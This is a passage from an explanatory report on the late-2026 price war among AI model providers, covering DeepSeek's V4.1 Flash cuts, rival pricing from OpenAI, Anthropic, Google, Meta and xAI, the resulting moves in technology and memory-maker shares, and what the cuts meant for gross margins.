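Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said after the release that what mattered was the price of a finished task, and that nothing on the market could match Sol and Luna on it. 爱范儿's *GPT-6新模型掀桌 “白菜价”杀进DeepSeek腹地* (2026), which reported his remark, described Luna as an attack on DeepSeek's home ground but judged V4.1 Flash clearly more capable overall. V4.1 Flash also has the higher published score on DeepSWE, the bug-fixing test. DeepSeek reported 74.2% for it, while Luna scored 66.6%, according to 虎嗅网's *OpenAI发布GPT-6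 Sol和Luna，API价格降至低价区间挑战DeepSeek* (2026). Each company ran its own tests, so the gap is only approximate.

### Anthropic's cuts

Anthropic had started lowering prices before DeepSeek's September cut. In August it made Claude Sonnet 5's introductory price permanent, at $2 for input and $10 for output. At the start of September it released Fable 5.1, a new version of its flagship, and cut the model's cached input price by 75%, to $0.25. Fable's other prices stayed at $10 for input and $50 for output.

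Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, about an hour before OpenAI released its new models. It charged $4 for input and $20 for output, 20% less than the $5 and $25 it had charged for each of the five previous versions of Opus. It also cut the price of cached input by 60%, from $0.50 to $0.20. Anthropic estimated that typical work would cost about 40% less overall because the model also needed fewer tokens (Franzen, 2026, *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5, beating Fable 5.1 on key agentic benchmarks*).

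The new price list cuts the cost of the agent job, which relies on the cache, by 39%, from $9.75 on Opus 5 to $5.90 on Opus 5.5, even if the model uses the same number of tokens. A customer who sends only new text saves 20%, and more if the model writes less.

Willison twice asked Opus 5.5, at its highest reasoning setting, to draw a pelican riding a bicycle. Both times it reached its limit of 128,000 output tokens while still reasoning, and each failed attempt cost $2.56.

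Anthropic made its biggest cut on 7 October with Claude Haiku 5.5, its small model. The year-old Haiku 4.5 had cost $1 and $5. Haiku 5.5 cost $0.10 and $0.50, with cached input at $0.01, the same rates as Luna. On the same day, Anthropic halved the price of cached input on Sonnet 5.5 to $0.10, as Rijo (2026) reported in *Anthropic Haiku 5.5 costs 90% less than 4.5*.

Haiku's low rates apply only to prompts of up to 100,000 tokens. Above that, every rate is five times as high, and the agent job costs 97.5 cents instead of 19.5 cents. In *Introducing Claude Haiku 5.5*, Willison (2026) also reports a "hidden price increase" because Haiku 5.5 divides text into tokens differently. A long prompt he tested contained about 25% more tokens than on Haiku 4.5.

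Anthropic's documentation lists the increase as up to about 30%, according to 机器之心's *价格暴降90%，多项测试超GPT-6 Luna！Anthropic最便宜模型来了*. At 30%, the same text costs 87% less than before in a short prompt but only 35% less in a long one. Anthropic expected the average cost of a comparable task to fall by about 75%.

量子位's *Claude新Haiku发布！暴击GPT-6 Luna，比梁文谷还便宜，OpenAI只能送重置卡挽尊* (2026) reported that Haiku 5.5 had overtaken V4.1 Flash and Zhipu's GLM-5.3-Flash, which it called the old "kill line" that a small model has to beat to be worth buying. Haiku scored 43 on Artificial Analysis' index at its highest setting, for about $0.21 per task, and 34 at its default setting, for about $0.05. Ten days later, DeepSeek's October update retook the lead with 45 points, at $0.26 per task during peak hours and half that off-peak.

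### Google, Meta and xAI

Google had discounted its small models before DeepSeek's cut. On 10 September, Gemini 3.7 Flash and Gemini 3.8 Flash both cost $0.75 for input and $3.75 for output, according to *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash debuts with $0.003/1M off-peak cached-input rate* (Franzen, 2026). The offer ran until 31 December, after which both prices would double. V4.1 Flash still cost a fifth as much as the discounted Gemini models for input off-peak and less than a sixth as much for output.

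Google's new Gemini 4 models did not close the gap. Gemini 4 Argon, released in October, cost $2 and $10. In November Google added Gemini 4 Hydrogen, the cheapest of the family, at $1.50 and $7.50, which is 15 times Luna's prices (Willison, 2026). Hydrogen also powered Google's free tier and the AI features in its search engine, so Google had uses for it besides competing with DeepSeek for API customers.

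On 10 September, Meta was also selling its cheapest offer, a "Contributor" version of its Muse Spark models, for $0.10 and $0.20, while the regular version cost $1.25 and $4.25. The name suggests that Contributor customers let Meta use their requests to improve its models, which would explain a discount of more than 90%. If so, a hospital or law firm with confidential files would have to pay the regular price, and the Contributor rate is a poor comparison for V4.1 Flash.

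On 9 November Meta released a small model, Muse Ember, at Luna's prices of $0.10 and $0.50. It charged $0.004 for cached input, close to DeepSeek's rate. The agent job costs 13.8 cents on Muse Ember, less than on V4.1 Flash at any hour. But Meta triples its rates for prompts over 200,000 tokens, which raises the cost of the job to 41 cents.

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, kept its prices the same. Grok 4.6 cost $2 for input and $6 for output on 10 September, and so did Grok 4.7, which replaced it on 21 September. Grok's output was cheap for a large model, but xAI took only 75% off for cached input, so agents paid more than those two prices suggest.

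The table gives each model's price per million tokens and the cost of the agent job, in dollars. It assumes that every model uses the same number of tokens and that no prompt is long enough to trigger a surcharge. GPT-6.1 Sol is the autumn update of GPT-6 Sol, and OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.1 Sol* announced that cached input would be half the price.

| Model | Cached input | Uncached input | Output | Job, 95% cached |
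|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Ember | $0.004 | $0.10 | $0.50 | $0.14 |
| V4.1 Flash, off-peak | $0.003 | $0.15 | $0.60 | $0.16 |
| GPT-6 Luna | $0.01 | $0.10 | $0.50 | $0.20 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | $0.01 | $0.10 | $0.50 | $0.20 |
| V4.1 Flash, peak | $0.006 | $0.30 | $1.20 | $0.33 |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | $0.075 | $1.50 | $7.50 | $2.21 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | $0.10 | $2.00 | $10.00 | $2.95 |
| Gemini 4 Argon, until 30 November | $0.10 | $2.00 | $10.00 | $2.95 |
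| GPT-6 Sol | $0.20 | $2.00 | $10.00 | $3.90 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $0.20 | $4.00 | $20.00 | $5.90 |
| Grok 4.7 | $0.50 | $2.00 | $6.00 | $6.35 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | $0.25 | $10.00 | $50.00 | $12.38 |
| GPT-6 Astra | $1.00 | $10.00 | $50.00 | $19.50 |

### Whether the cuts answered DeepSeek

Many of the American price cuts came too early to be a response to V4.1 Flash.

| Date | Price change |
|---|---|
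| 30 July | OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 Luna by 80% and Terra by 20% |
| August | Anthropic makes Sonnet 5's introductory price permanent |
| 17 August | **DeepSeek raises its prices** |
| 21 August | OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 Sol from $5 and $30 to $4 and $20 |
| Early September | Anthropic cuts cached input on Fable by 75% |
| By 10 September | Google's Gemini Flash discount and Meta's Contributor rate are in force |
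| 10 September | **DeepSeek cuts its prices with V4.1 Flash** |
| 22 September | Anthropic releases Opus 5.5, and OpenAI releases GPT-6 Sol and Luna |
| 7 October | Anthropic releases Haiku 5.5 |
| 9 November | Meta releases Muse Ember |

The August price cut to GPT-5.6 Sol is the clearest case. *Sol now costs over 20% less*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, describes it as a promotion lasting until at least 21 November. The cut began four days after DeepSeek raised its own models' prices.

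OpenAI attributed its September prices to better inference (running a model) and caching. In July, it had written that each generation of models should do more work at a lower cost. Customers were also asking for lower bills. *Better Call Sol the Workhorse* quotes Altman at the launch of GPT-5.6 in July: "we have heard enterprises on their concerns about AI costs". These explanations are plausible but, as with DeepSeek's own cut, competition may also have been a cause.

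Commentators saw pressure from China, as Axios had in July. On 21 September, Ζαφειροπούλου (2026) wrote in *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash* that the new model added to the pressure on OpenAI and Anthropic, especially with possible stock market listings ahead. The article cites Bloomberg Intelligence's view that Chinese companies were putting market share ahead of profit margins, which was turning AI into a commodity faster. It also reports that Artificial Analysis called the contested part of the market the "DeepSeek death zone", where a rival must match DeepSeek's prices or prove that its model is better. These comments predate the cuts of 22 September, so they describe a motive but can't confirm that anyone acted on it.

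The prices themselves point mostly to rivalry among the American companies:

- GPT-6 Sol cost exactly as much as Claude Sonnet 5.
- Opus 5.5 cost exactly as much as GPT-5.6 Sol, whose successor OpenAI released at half that price about an hour later.
- Haiku 5.5 matched all three of Luna's basic rates, and Muse Ember matched two of them.

*OpenAI cuts API prices in half for GPT-6 Sol, Luna models* (The News International, 2026) reported that the two releases on 22 September came 90 minutes apart and that the timing appeared deliberate. The companies also copied each other's subscription offers. In early October, Anthropic began giving customers on its $100, $200 and $500 monthly plans the same amount in API credits, and OpenAI introduced almost the same deal at the end of the month.

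Luna is harder to explain this way. After the July cut, it already cost a fifth as much as Haiku 4.5 for input and less than Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite (Willison, 2026). OpenAI didn't need to halve the price again to stay below Anthropic or Google. Apart from Meta's Contributor rate, only Chinese models undercut Luna in mid-September, including V4.1 Flash off-peak and the small models from Xiaomi, Alibaba and Zhipu. Luna's new prices were just low enough to beat V4.1 Flash on uncached input and output.

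DeepSeek can't have prompted Luna's release, because twelve days is too short to develop a model. It may have influenced Luna's price, which OpenAI could have set in that time; Alibaba had changed its price within a day of Zhipu's August launch. OpenAI may equally have wanted to make new, high-volume uses affordable, and no executive is on record naming DeepSeek as the reason. If Chinese prices did lower Luna's price, they also indirectly affected Haiku 5.5 and Muse Ember, since Anthropic and Meta both matched Luna.

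American companies also moved closer to DeepSeek's discount on cached input. OpenAI and Anthropic had normally taken 90% off. The discount rose to 95% on Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol and was 96% on Muse Ember, compared with 98% at DeepSeek. But DeepSeek had offered such discounts since April, and Anthropic cut Fable's price before V4.1 Flash came out. The spread of agents also gave every provider the same reason to make cached input cheaper.

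### Why flagship models stayed expensive

In July, the best model in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 family cost five times as much per token as the smallest, but in late September Astra cost 100 times as much as Luna. Willison observed that the price war was affecting the models below the flagships, while Astra and Fable 5.1 both remained at $10 and $50.

Many competing models can do the work of small models. OpenAI recommended Luna for summarizing, extracting facts from documents and answering simple questions. A customer can test several models on a few hundred such tasks and choose the cheapest one that passes, so a provider that charges more soon loses business. Few models could replace Astra or Fable on the hardest work, where a mistake can cost far more than the tokens.

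Large models also need more hardware per token, so a provider short of chips has the same reason as Moonshot not to cut prices to attract more customers.

High flagship prices sent some work to cheaper models. In August the developer Drew Breunig, quoted by Willison, wrote that Fable was incredible but cost so much that programmers "started to think about what work went where". He said Opus, GPT-5.6, Kimi K3 and even GLM were good enough for most of their code. This made the middle of the market worth competing for, and OpenAI and Anthropic cut prices there on 22 September.

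US providers' cheaper models then began to compete with their own flagships. Opus 5.5 scored 58 on Artificial Analysis' index, compared with 53 for Fable 5.1, but cost 60% less per token of uncached input and output. OpenAI advertised GPT-6.1 Sol as nearly as capable as Astra at a fifth of the price. Customers could buy flagship-level ability for much less than in early September, although the flagships' prices stayed the same.

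Anthropic released Fable 5.2 on 9 November at $8 and $40, 20% less than before. OpenAI matched those prices with GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November and cut Astra's cached input price from $1 to $0.40. These cuts lowered the cost of the agent job on Astra from $19.50 to $11.80, still more than 70 times its off-peak cost on V4.1 Flash.

### Prices at the end of the year

OpenAI kept its September prices for Sol and Luna. GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6.2 Sol cost $2 and $10, the same as GPT-6 Sol, and Luna still cost $0.10 and $0.50 in mid-November. In late October, OpenAI replaced its mid-range Terra model, which had cost $2 and $12, with GPT-6.1 Terra, at $1 and $5. The end of the GPT-5.6 Sol promotion mattered little, because customers could move to a newer Sol for half the promotional price.

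Google, by contrast, was due to double the prices of Gemini 4 Argon and its sister model Carbon on 1 December, to $4 and $20, a month before the Gemini 3.7 and 3.8 Flash discounts were due to end. Argon could remain good value because it used few tokens. Willison reported that running Artificial Analysis' full set of tests cost $2,407 on Argon at its launch price, compared with $5,324 on GPT-6 Astra. At the doubled price, the tests would cost about $4,800 on Argon, slightly less than the $4,967 they cost on Grok 4.7, which charged half as much for uncached input.

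## How technology stocks moved

Investors could not trade shares in DeepSeek, which was still private in September, but they sold shares in its competitors and in AI hardware makers. In Hong Kong, the model developers Zhipu and MiniMax closed down more than 10% and nearly 9%, respectively, on 10 September. In Seoul the next day, the memory makers Samsung and SK Hynix fell 3.5% and 2.2%. In New York, the technology-heavy Nasdaq Composite lost 0.65% on 10 September and gained 0.96% the next day.

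DeepSeek probably contributed to the falls in Hong Kong. It may have added to the selling of memory makers' shares, but oil prices and interest rates better explain the decline of the wider US market.

### Two different fears

Zhipu and MiniMax sell access to their models. If DeepSeek charges less, they have to lower their prices or risk losing customers, and either would reduce their income.

The worry about memory makers was that AI companies might buy less memory if other developers copied V4.1 Flash's smaller KV cache. That cache needs a quarter of the HBM and an eighth of the SSD space that V4 Flash's cache needed.

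The fears for Zhipu and for memory makers partly contradict each other. A price cut that attracts many new users hurts Zhipu but increases demand for memory. Zhipu could benefit from the smaller cache that hurts memory makers, because DeepSeek published its methods and Zhipu can use them to lower its own costs.

News of the price cut reached investors a day before news of the new design. Yicai reported the cut at 9:08am on 9 September, before the Hong Kong market opened, and DeepSeek explained the design when it released the model on 10 September.

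### Zhipu and MiniMax

The table shows how far each share had moved from the previous day's close. The intraday figures are snapshots from news reports, so the shares may have finished the day higher or lower.

| Date | Type of figure | Zhipu | MiniMax | Other news |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 September | Intraday, 2:20pm | Down over 12% | Down over 8% | DeepSeek tests V4.1 Flash |
| 10 September | Midday | −7.88% | −6.73% | DeepSeek's new prices take effect |
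| 10 September | Close | Down over 10% | Down nearly 9% | Same |
| 11 September | Intraday, 3:38pm | Down over 3% | Down over 7% | Reports of prices "under one cent" |
| 14 September | Close | −9.08% | −6.52% | Zhipu's share sale, calls to slow AI |
| 15 September | Intraday, 3:10pm | −7.35% | −7.53% | Same |
| 25 September | Intraday low | HK$610.50 | – | Price cuts by several companies |
| 28 September | Intraday, 9:44am | −5.5% | Down over 10% | – |

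Zhipu had the largest fall in the table, down more than 12% on the afternoon of 8 September. DeepSeek didn't announce its new prices until the next day, so the price cut can't explain the fall. 每日经济新闻's *港股应用软件股持续大幅走低，智谱跌超12%，MiniMax跌超8%* (2026) gave no reason for it. DeepSeek's test of the new model may have unsettled investors, but they didn't yet know the model's price.

By midday on 10 September, Zhipu's shares had fallen 29.58% since the start of the month and MiniMax's 14.27%, according to 东方财富网's *DeepSeek调价引余震 智谱月内跌幅接近30%* (2026). Without that morning's falls, the losses would have been about 24% and 8%, so more than half of each company's loss came before the day the new prices took effect.

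Investors had other reasons to sell on 10 September. The investment bank Jefferies had just cut its valuation of Zhipu's cloud business from 50 times annual sales to 30 times, a 40% reduction for the same sales. Jefferies considered the Chinese market for language models overcrowded. It preferred large cloud companies, which have their own computing power and stronger finances, to independent developers that face rising rents for chips.

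DeepSeek's reported plans for a stock market listing were another reason. 东方财富网's *恒科跌超2%再次逼近年内低点 ，大模型双雄集体大跌 发生了什么？* (2026) reported that DeepSeek had hired the broker CITIC Securities to prepare a listing in Shanghai, and that analysts thought it could draw money away from similar companies. That effect would be unrelated to token prices. Peng (2026), in *DeepSeek Ships V4.1-Flash, Enflame Goes Public, and Anthropic's New Accusation*, put DeepSeek's reported valuation at about $74 billion. DeepSeek had not commented on the reports.

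On 11 September the selling spread to other software companies. Unisound, which makes speech recognition software, fell more than 8% during the day, and Marketingforce, which sells marketing software, fell more than 7%. 金融界's *港股异动丨应用软件股再度集体下跌，DeepSeek再推低价AI模型* (2026) linked the falls to DeepSeek's price of under one US cent per million tokens, which applied only to cached input. Cheaper models could also lower costs for software companies that use them. The breadth of the selling suggests that investors were selling Hong Kong's AI-related shares in general, without working out which companies the new prices would hurt.

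A share sale more directly explains Zhipu's fall on 14 September. The evening before, the company announced that it would sell new shares at HK$714 each, almost 10% below the last closing price of HK$793, and issue bonds convertible into shares. New shares reduce existing shareholders' percentage stakes, and few investors will pay much more than the company's own offer price. Zhipu closed at about HK$721, just above the offer price, and by the next afternoon was trading at HK$668, 6% below it.

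MiniMax fell 6.52% on 14 September, so Zhipu's share sale can't explain all the selling. The Hong Kong newspaper 香港商報, in *智譜跌破配售價 港股大模型「雙雄」大跌不止* (2026), also pointed to steady selling by mainland Chinese investors and to calls from leading AI executives to slow development.

On 25 September Zhipu traded as low as HK$610.50, 23% below its close two weeks earlier. The company was then worth about HK$300 billion. 东方财富网 attributed the fall to DeepSeek's price cut and the cuts that followed, but did not mention the share sale, which explains much of the mid-month decline. On 28 September MiniMax fell more than 10% within 15 minutes of the opening. 每日经济新闻's *港股大模型板块走低，MiniMax跌超10%，智谱跌5.5%* (2026) gave no reason for the drop.

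### How much of Zhipu's fall the market explains

A share can fall simply because the whole market is falling. Researchers allow for this by calculating an abnormal return, which is the share's own move minus the move that the market's performance would predict:

**abnormal return = share's return − β × index's return**

Beta (β) measures how strongly a share usually moves with the index. If the index falls 2%, a share with a β of 1 is expected to fall 2%, and a share with a β of 2 is expected to fall 4%.

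On 10 September the Hang Seng Tech Index, which tracks large technology companies listed in Hong Kong, closed down 2.04%. Zhipu closed down just over 10%. Using 10%, the result is:

- With a β of 1: −10% − (−2.04%) = −7.96%
- With a β of 1.5: −10% − (1.5 × −2.04%) = −6.94%
- With a β of 2: −10% − (2 × −2.04%) = −5.92%

Zhipu fell about 6 to 8 percentage points more than expected from the market's decline. That decline could explain Zhipu's whole fall only if the stock's β were about 4.9, which would be extraordinarily high. Assuming a β of 1, MiniMax's abnormal return was almost −7%.

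Something specific to these companies or their industry clearly happened that day. The calculation may understate its effect, because the index includes Baidu, which sells its own AI models and fell more than 3%. If DeepSeek's prices contributed to that fall, subtracting the index also removes a little of the effect being measured.

However, an abnormal return of −8% is less unusual for Zhipu than it would be for a steadier share. Researchers usually compare an abnormal return with the share's normal daily variation, and call it unusual if it is more than 2 standard deviations from normal. If Zhipu's daily abnormal returns had a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, −8% would be only 1.6 standard deviations from normal. If the standard deviation were 3 points, −8% would be 2.7 standard deviations away, well past the threshold.

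Zhipu's price history suggests higher volatility. In April, 每日经济新闻 reported intraday falls of more than 16% on one day and more than 10% on another. The share reached HK$2,980 in June and had fallen nearly 80% from there by mid-September. MiniMax fell from HK$1,330 in March to HK$186.20 in July. Both shares rebounded strongly in August before dropping again.

Investors in Hong Kong could read about the price cut before trading began on 9 September, so a calculation of abnormal returns for 10 September misses their first reaction. Adding up the abnormal returns for both days would be a better test, but it still couldn't separate the effect of the price cut from that of DeepSeek's listing plans or the Jefferies report, because investors learned of all three at about the same time.

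The size of the falls and the companies affected both suggest that DeepSeek's new prices had some effect. Zhipu and MiniMax, which sell the product that DeepSeek had just made cheaper, both dropped much further than the index. But the share price moves on 10 September aren't enough to determine how much of Zhipu's fall came from the new prices.

### Memory makers

Samsung and SK Hynix supply much of the world's memory, including high-bandwidth memory (HBM) for AI chips. Their shares fell 3.5% and 2.2% respectively on 11 September, the day after DeepSeek described how little memory V4.1 Flash needed. Bloomberg's *DeepSeek tests South Korean memory makers’ stocks with demand doubts* (2026) reported that this had added to investors' concerns about technology shares, alongside fears of higher US interest rates.

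The falls were small for the two companies, as Bloomberg noted that daily moves of 5% or more were still common for both. Private investors in South Korea, who had driven the shares up earlier in the year, had sold about $10 billion worth of them in September. Chip shares had also fallen in New York overnight, before trading began in Seoul.

SK Hynix fell less than Samsung, even though it depends more on memory chips than Samsung, which also makes phones and televisions. This doesn't fit well with fear of weaker memory demand as the main cause, since SK Hynix should then have fallen further.

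Most investors saw the news as a short-term setback, according to Bloomberg. Ha SeokKeun, chief investment officer at Eugene Asset Management, agreed that DeepSeek's model could worry investors in the near term. But he expected new models from Meta and OpenAI to matter more by "boosting actual AI usage and semiconductor demand".

This reply is based on the idea that making something more efficient can increase total demand for it. If running an AI model costs less, companies use it for more work and may need more memory. Economists call this the Jevons paradox, after William Stanley Jevons, who argued in the nineteenth century that more efficient steam engines would increase coal use.

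If the cache needs a quarter of the memory per token, customers have to keep four times as many tokens in it to cancel out the saving. DeepSeek's September price cut made the agent job from earlier sections about a third cheaper, and a discount of that size is unlikely to quadruple demand on its own.

But the cache takes up only part of a chip's HBM, since the model's parameters have to fit there too. If each took half of the memory, a cache a quarter of the size would cut the total needed by 37.5%. A 60% increase in use would then cancel the saving, if the memory for parameters grew along with use. V4.1 Flash also has more parameters, which offsets some of the saving.

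A provider that needs less memory for its cache can't easily buy less high-bandwidth memory (HBM), because each AI chip comes with a fixed amount and buying less would mean buying fewer chips. A provider short of computing power will probably serve more customers with its existing chips and keep ordering new ones.

V4 Flash, released in April, shrank the cache by an even larger proportion than V4.1 Flash did, but Samsung and SK Hynix shares kept rising sharply through June. DeepSeek's efficiency may have slowed the growth in memory demand, but other AI companies were expanding quickly enough to hide any such effect.

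The shares were also already cheap, which limits how far bad news can push their prices down. Both companies traded at about four times expected annual earnings, compared with 19 times for the Philadelphia Semiconductor Index, which tracks large chip companies. Isaac Thong, a fund manager at Aberdeen, told Bloomberg he was more positive about South Korean memory makers than about any other chip companies. Other investors avoided the shares because their prices swung so much. Matthew Tuttle, head of Tuttle Capital Management, said most investors could get the same returns elsewhere with far less volatility.

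### US technology shares on 10 and 11 September

The table shows closing moves in New York, where SK Hynix also has a listing.

| Date | Nasdaq Composite | Micron | SK Hynix |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 September | −0.32% | −1.61% | +4.83% |
| 9 September | −0.64% | +2.75% | +7.05% |
| 10 September | −0.65% | Down nearly 5% | Down over 5% |
| 14 September | −0.56% | −5.25% | – |
| 22 September | +0.45% | +5% | Up over 3% |

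The Nasdaq fell by almost the same percentage the day before V4.1 Flash came out as it did on release day. The US market fell for the fourth session in a row on 10 September, and the first three declines came before the release.

Xinhua's *U.S. stocks fall as higher oil prices, wholesale inflation reinforces rate-hike bets* (2026) attributed the decline to oil and inflation and did not mention DeepSeek. The war with Iran was disrupting oil supplies, and US crude rose 6.7% in a day to $102.48 a barrel. New figures showed wholesale prices had risen 5.4% in a year. Traders put the chance of an interest rate rise the following week at 73%, up from 64% before the figures came out. AP (2026) also attributed the decline to the jump in oil prices.

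Higher interest rates tend to hurt technology shares more than most other shares. Investors value these companies largely for profits they expect many years from now, and those profits are worth less today when safe bonds pay more.

Companies that supply AI infrastructure fell much further than the Nasdaq on 10 September. At the close:

- Nvidia was down more than 2%, AMD 3.36% and Intel 5.57%.
- The server makers Dell and Hewlett Packard Enterprise were down 5.35% and 6.25%.
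- SanDisk, which makes the flash memory used in SSDs, was down more than 4%.
- CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, was among the biggest losers, according to 24/7 Wall St.

中金在线's *全球市场：美股三大指数收跌 存储板块下挫 美油大涨逾8%* (2026) reported that memory companies led the decline among chip shares. 金融界 reported that the chip index was already down 2.43% shortly after the market opened.

DeepSeek may have contributed to the fall in memory shares. On 9 September oil passed $100 a barrel and the yield on ten-year US government bonds reached its highest level since November 2023, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks close lower as Brent oil tops 100 dollars* (2026). Chip shares still rose slightly that day. By then investors knew about DeepSeek's lower prices, but not about V4.1 Flash's smaller cache. Memory shares fell only after DeepSeek published the design.

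Other explanations fit the same timing. The inflation figures also came out before trading began on 10 September, so the opening prices reflected both pieces of news. SK Hynix had risen 7.05% to a record the day before, the Chinese financial news service 财联社 reported, so many investors had a profit to take. The stock fell more than 5% but was still slightly higher than two days earlier.

The memory explanation also fits poorly with the fall in server makers' shares. Dell and Hewlett Packard Enterprise buy memory for their machines, so weaker memory demand could lower their costs. Investors may have feared that more efficient models would reduce spending on all AI hardware, or they may have wanted to own fewer risky shares.

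24/7 Wall St. made the first of these arguments on the day of the release, writing that a small model beating a larger, more expensive one undermined the case for heavy investment in AI infrastructure. The post went up at 4:36pm in New York, after the market had closed, so it can't have caused that day's falls.

Investors still seemed to believe in demand for AI computing, judging by Oracle's shares. The company runs large data centres for AI customers. Its shares fell more than 5% during trading on 10 September, then rose nearly 7% after hours that evening after it reported better results than investors had expected.

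The Nasdaq rose 0.96% on 11 September, more than making up for its loss the day before. Storage companies were still weak in early trading, with SanDisk down more than 3%, Seagate 2.9% and Western Digital 1.96%, according to 每日经济新闻's *美股存储板块走弱，闪迪跌超3%* (2026). Investors may still have been worried about V4.1 Flash's lower storage needs. However, this less easily explains the falls in Seagate and Western Digital, which mainly make hard disks, because DeepSeek keeps its cache on SSDs.

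Alibaba's US-listed shares showed even less sign of a DeepSeek effect, although Alibaba sells competing models. They fell 0.77% on 10 September, while the Nasdaq Golden Dragon China Index, which tracks Chinese companies listed in the US, fell 0.66%. Assuming a β of 1, Alibaba's abnormal return was −0.11%. The shares had fallen 2.89% the day before, when the index fell 2.09%. Alibaba earns most of its money from online shopping and other services, so lower prices for AI models matter less to it than to Zhipu.

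### The sell-off of 14 September

US technology shares fell again on Monday 14 September, two trading days after the release of V4.1 Flash. Nvidia lost 3.36%, Micron 5.25% and Intel 5.59%. Micron fell slightly more than it had on 10 September, but DeepSeek had little to do with the drop.

CBS News' *Tech stocks slump after AI execs call for industry slowdown* (2026) attributed the fall in technology stocks to statements by AI companies' leaders. On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had written that companies should develop their most advanced models more slowly because of the safety risks. Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed. Investors worried that slower development would mean less spending on chips and data centres.

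Xinhua and dpa-AFX's *Aktien New York* (2026) gave the same main explanation. The yield on ten-year US government bonds also rose above 5% for the first time since October 2023, and oil remained expensive. David Wagner, a portfolio manager at Aptus Capital Advisors, told Xinhua that slower growth in AI spending might reduce profits but would leave companies with more cash, which could support their share prices.

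The calls for a slowdown also make it harder to isolate DeepSeek's effect on Hong Kong stocks. MiniMax fell 6.52% that day and was down another 7.53% during trading on 15 September. Its losses after 10 September therefore include the effect of a separate debate about AI safety as well as any response to DeepSeek.

### The rally that followed

The US market soon recovered as the pressures of the second week of September eased. On 21 September the Nasdaq rose 2.26% to a record close of 27,122.09, about 4% above its level on 10 September. The Straits Times' *Nasdaq notches record-high close, AI optimism reignites and US Treasury yields retreat* (2026) attributed the rise to gains in AI shares, lower bond yields and cheaper oil.

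Another record followed on 22 September, the day OpenAI and Anthropic released cheaper models. SanDisk rose more than 6%, and the chip index reached its highest close since mid-July, according to 每日经济新闻. Investors bought memory shares that day. If they had feared that lower prices would damage the whole AI industry, they could have sold Nvidia or Micron, although neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had shares they could sell.

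*AI交易回归，纳指创出新高，存储全线领涨* linked the rally to the popularity of Meta's new AI assistant, rising profit forecasts and reports of progress in AI talks between the US and China. Rosenblatt analyst Kevin Cassidy had also just recommended SanDisk. He argued that AI companies were starting to care more about the performance and reliable supply of flash memory, and less about the lowest price. SanDisk had signed long-term agreements with eight large customers, which he thought would make demand easier to predict.

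Cassidy's argument leaves open whether a smaller cache affects memory demand. But less than two weeks after DeepSeek described its smaller cache, investors were paying more for shares in a company that makes the chips inside SSDs.

### Memory shares by late November

Samsung and SK Hynix shares did much worse in the autumn, falling by about 33% and 34% over the three months to 20 November (Lee, 2026, *AI spending binge puts Samsung, SK at risk of memory price collapse*). These losses are weak evidence of V4.1 Flash's effect, because the period began about three weeks before its release and included many other events.

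Even if DeepSeek caused all of the fall in Samsung's and SK Hynix's share prices on 11 September, its effect that day would equal only about a tenth of Samsung's three-month loss and a fifteenth of SK Hynix's.

In November, investors worried mainly that the memory boom was ending. Jim Handy, an American chip analyst interviewed by Lee, expected Google, Meta, Amazon and OpenAI to slow their spending on AI at some point. The companies were spending roughly 40% of their revenue on capital investment, which he thought they could sustain only if demand for AI kept growing rapidly. Many South Korean analysts worried more about rising production.

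Handy attributed high memory prices to a shortage that arose because manufacturers had planned production two years earlier and underestimated demand. He expected prices to eventually return to their 2024 level and warned that memory makers' gross margins could fall from above 80% to almost zero within about two quarters.

More efficient models could contribute to such a downturn if they let AI companies buy fewer chips. But Handy's forecast depends on how fast demand for AI grows and how much the largest companies spend, and it would hold even if no developer copied DeepSeek's smaller cache.

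## What the price cuts meant for profit margins

DeepSeek has not published what V4.1 Flash costs to serve, so its margin on the model is unknown. The evidence suggests that its September prices covered the direct cost of serving paying customers, though perhaps not the cost of research, training and a free chat app. Zhipu and MiniMax were losing money before the cut, and their latest results end in June. Anthropic's results through the end of September show a lower margin, caused more by expensive computing capacity than by lower prices.

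### How a price cut changes the margin

The formula for gross margin is:

**gross margin = (price − serving cost) ÷ price**

Suppose a provider charges $1.00 per million tokens and spends $0.50 to serve them, a margin of 50%. If it then cuts the price by 60%, to $0.40, its new margin depends on how far its costs fall.

| Serving cost after the cut | Gross margin | Gross profit per million tokens | Volume needed for the same gross profit |
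|---|---|---|---|
| 20 cents (60% lower) | 50% | 20 cents | 2.5 times |
| 30 cents (40% lower) | 25% | 10 cents | 5 times |
| 40 cents (20% lower) | 0% | 0 | Impossible |
| 50 cents (unchanged) | −25% | −10 cents | Impossible |

If costs fall by the same percentage as the price, the margin stays at 50%. But the provider earns 20 cents per million tokens instead of 50, so it has to sell 2.5 times as many tokens to make the same gross profit. If the price is below the serving cost, extra customers increase the loss.

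Revenue follows a simpler rule:

**volume needed for the same revenue = 1 ÷ (1 − price cut)**

After a 60% price cut, a company needs to sell 2.5 times the volume (1 ÷ 0.4) to keep its revenue level. DeepSeek cut only its yuan price for cached input by that much. The agent job from earlier sections became about a third cheaper, so DeepSeek needed roughly 1.5 times the volume from customers with that mix of tokens. OpenAI's 80% cut to Luna in July required five times the volume.

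A company's gross margin is also the largest percentage by which it can cut its price before it sells below cost. A company with a 25% margin can cut its price by 25%, while one with a 70% margin can cut it by 70%.

### Whether DeepSeek's prices covered its costs

*DeepSeek-V3/R1 Inference System Overview* (2025) reports what DeepSeek's service cost to run over 24 hours in late February 2025. The company used an average of 227 machines with eight Nvidia H800 chips each. At an assumed rent of $2 per chip per hour, the machines would have cost $87,072 for the day. They processed 608 billion input tokens, 56% of them from the cache, and generated 168 billion output tokens.

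If DeepSeek had charged its R1 model's price for every token, its revenue would have been $562,027. DeepSeek said its profit would then have been 545% of its costs, which is a gross margin of 84.5%.

DeepSeek said its actual revenue was much lower than the theoretical figure because it charged less for V3 than for R1, gave discounts at night, and let people use its app and website for free. But it needed only 15.5% of the theoretical revenue to pay for the machines.

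The 2025 figures allow a rough test of the new prices. At V4.1 Flash's off-peak rates, the same day's traffic would have earned:

- 342 billion cached tokens at $0.003 per million: $1,026
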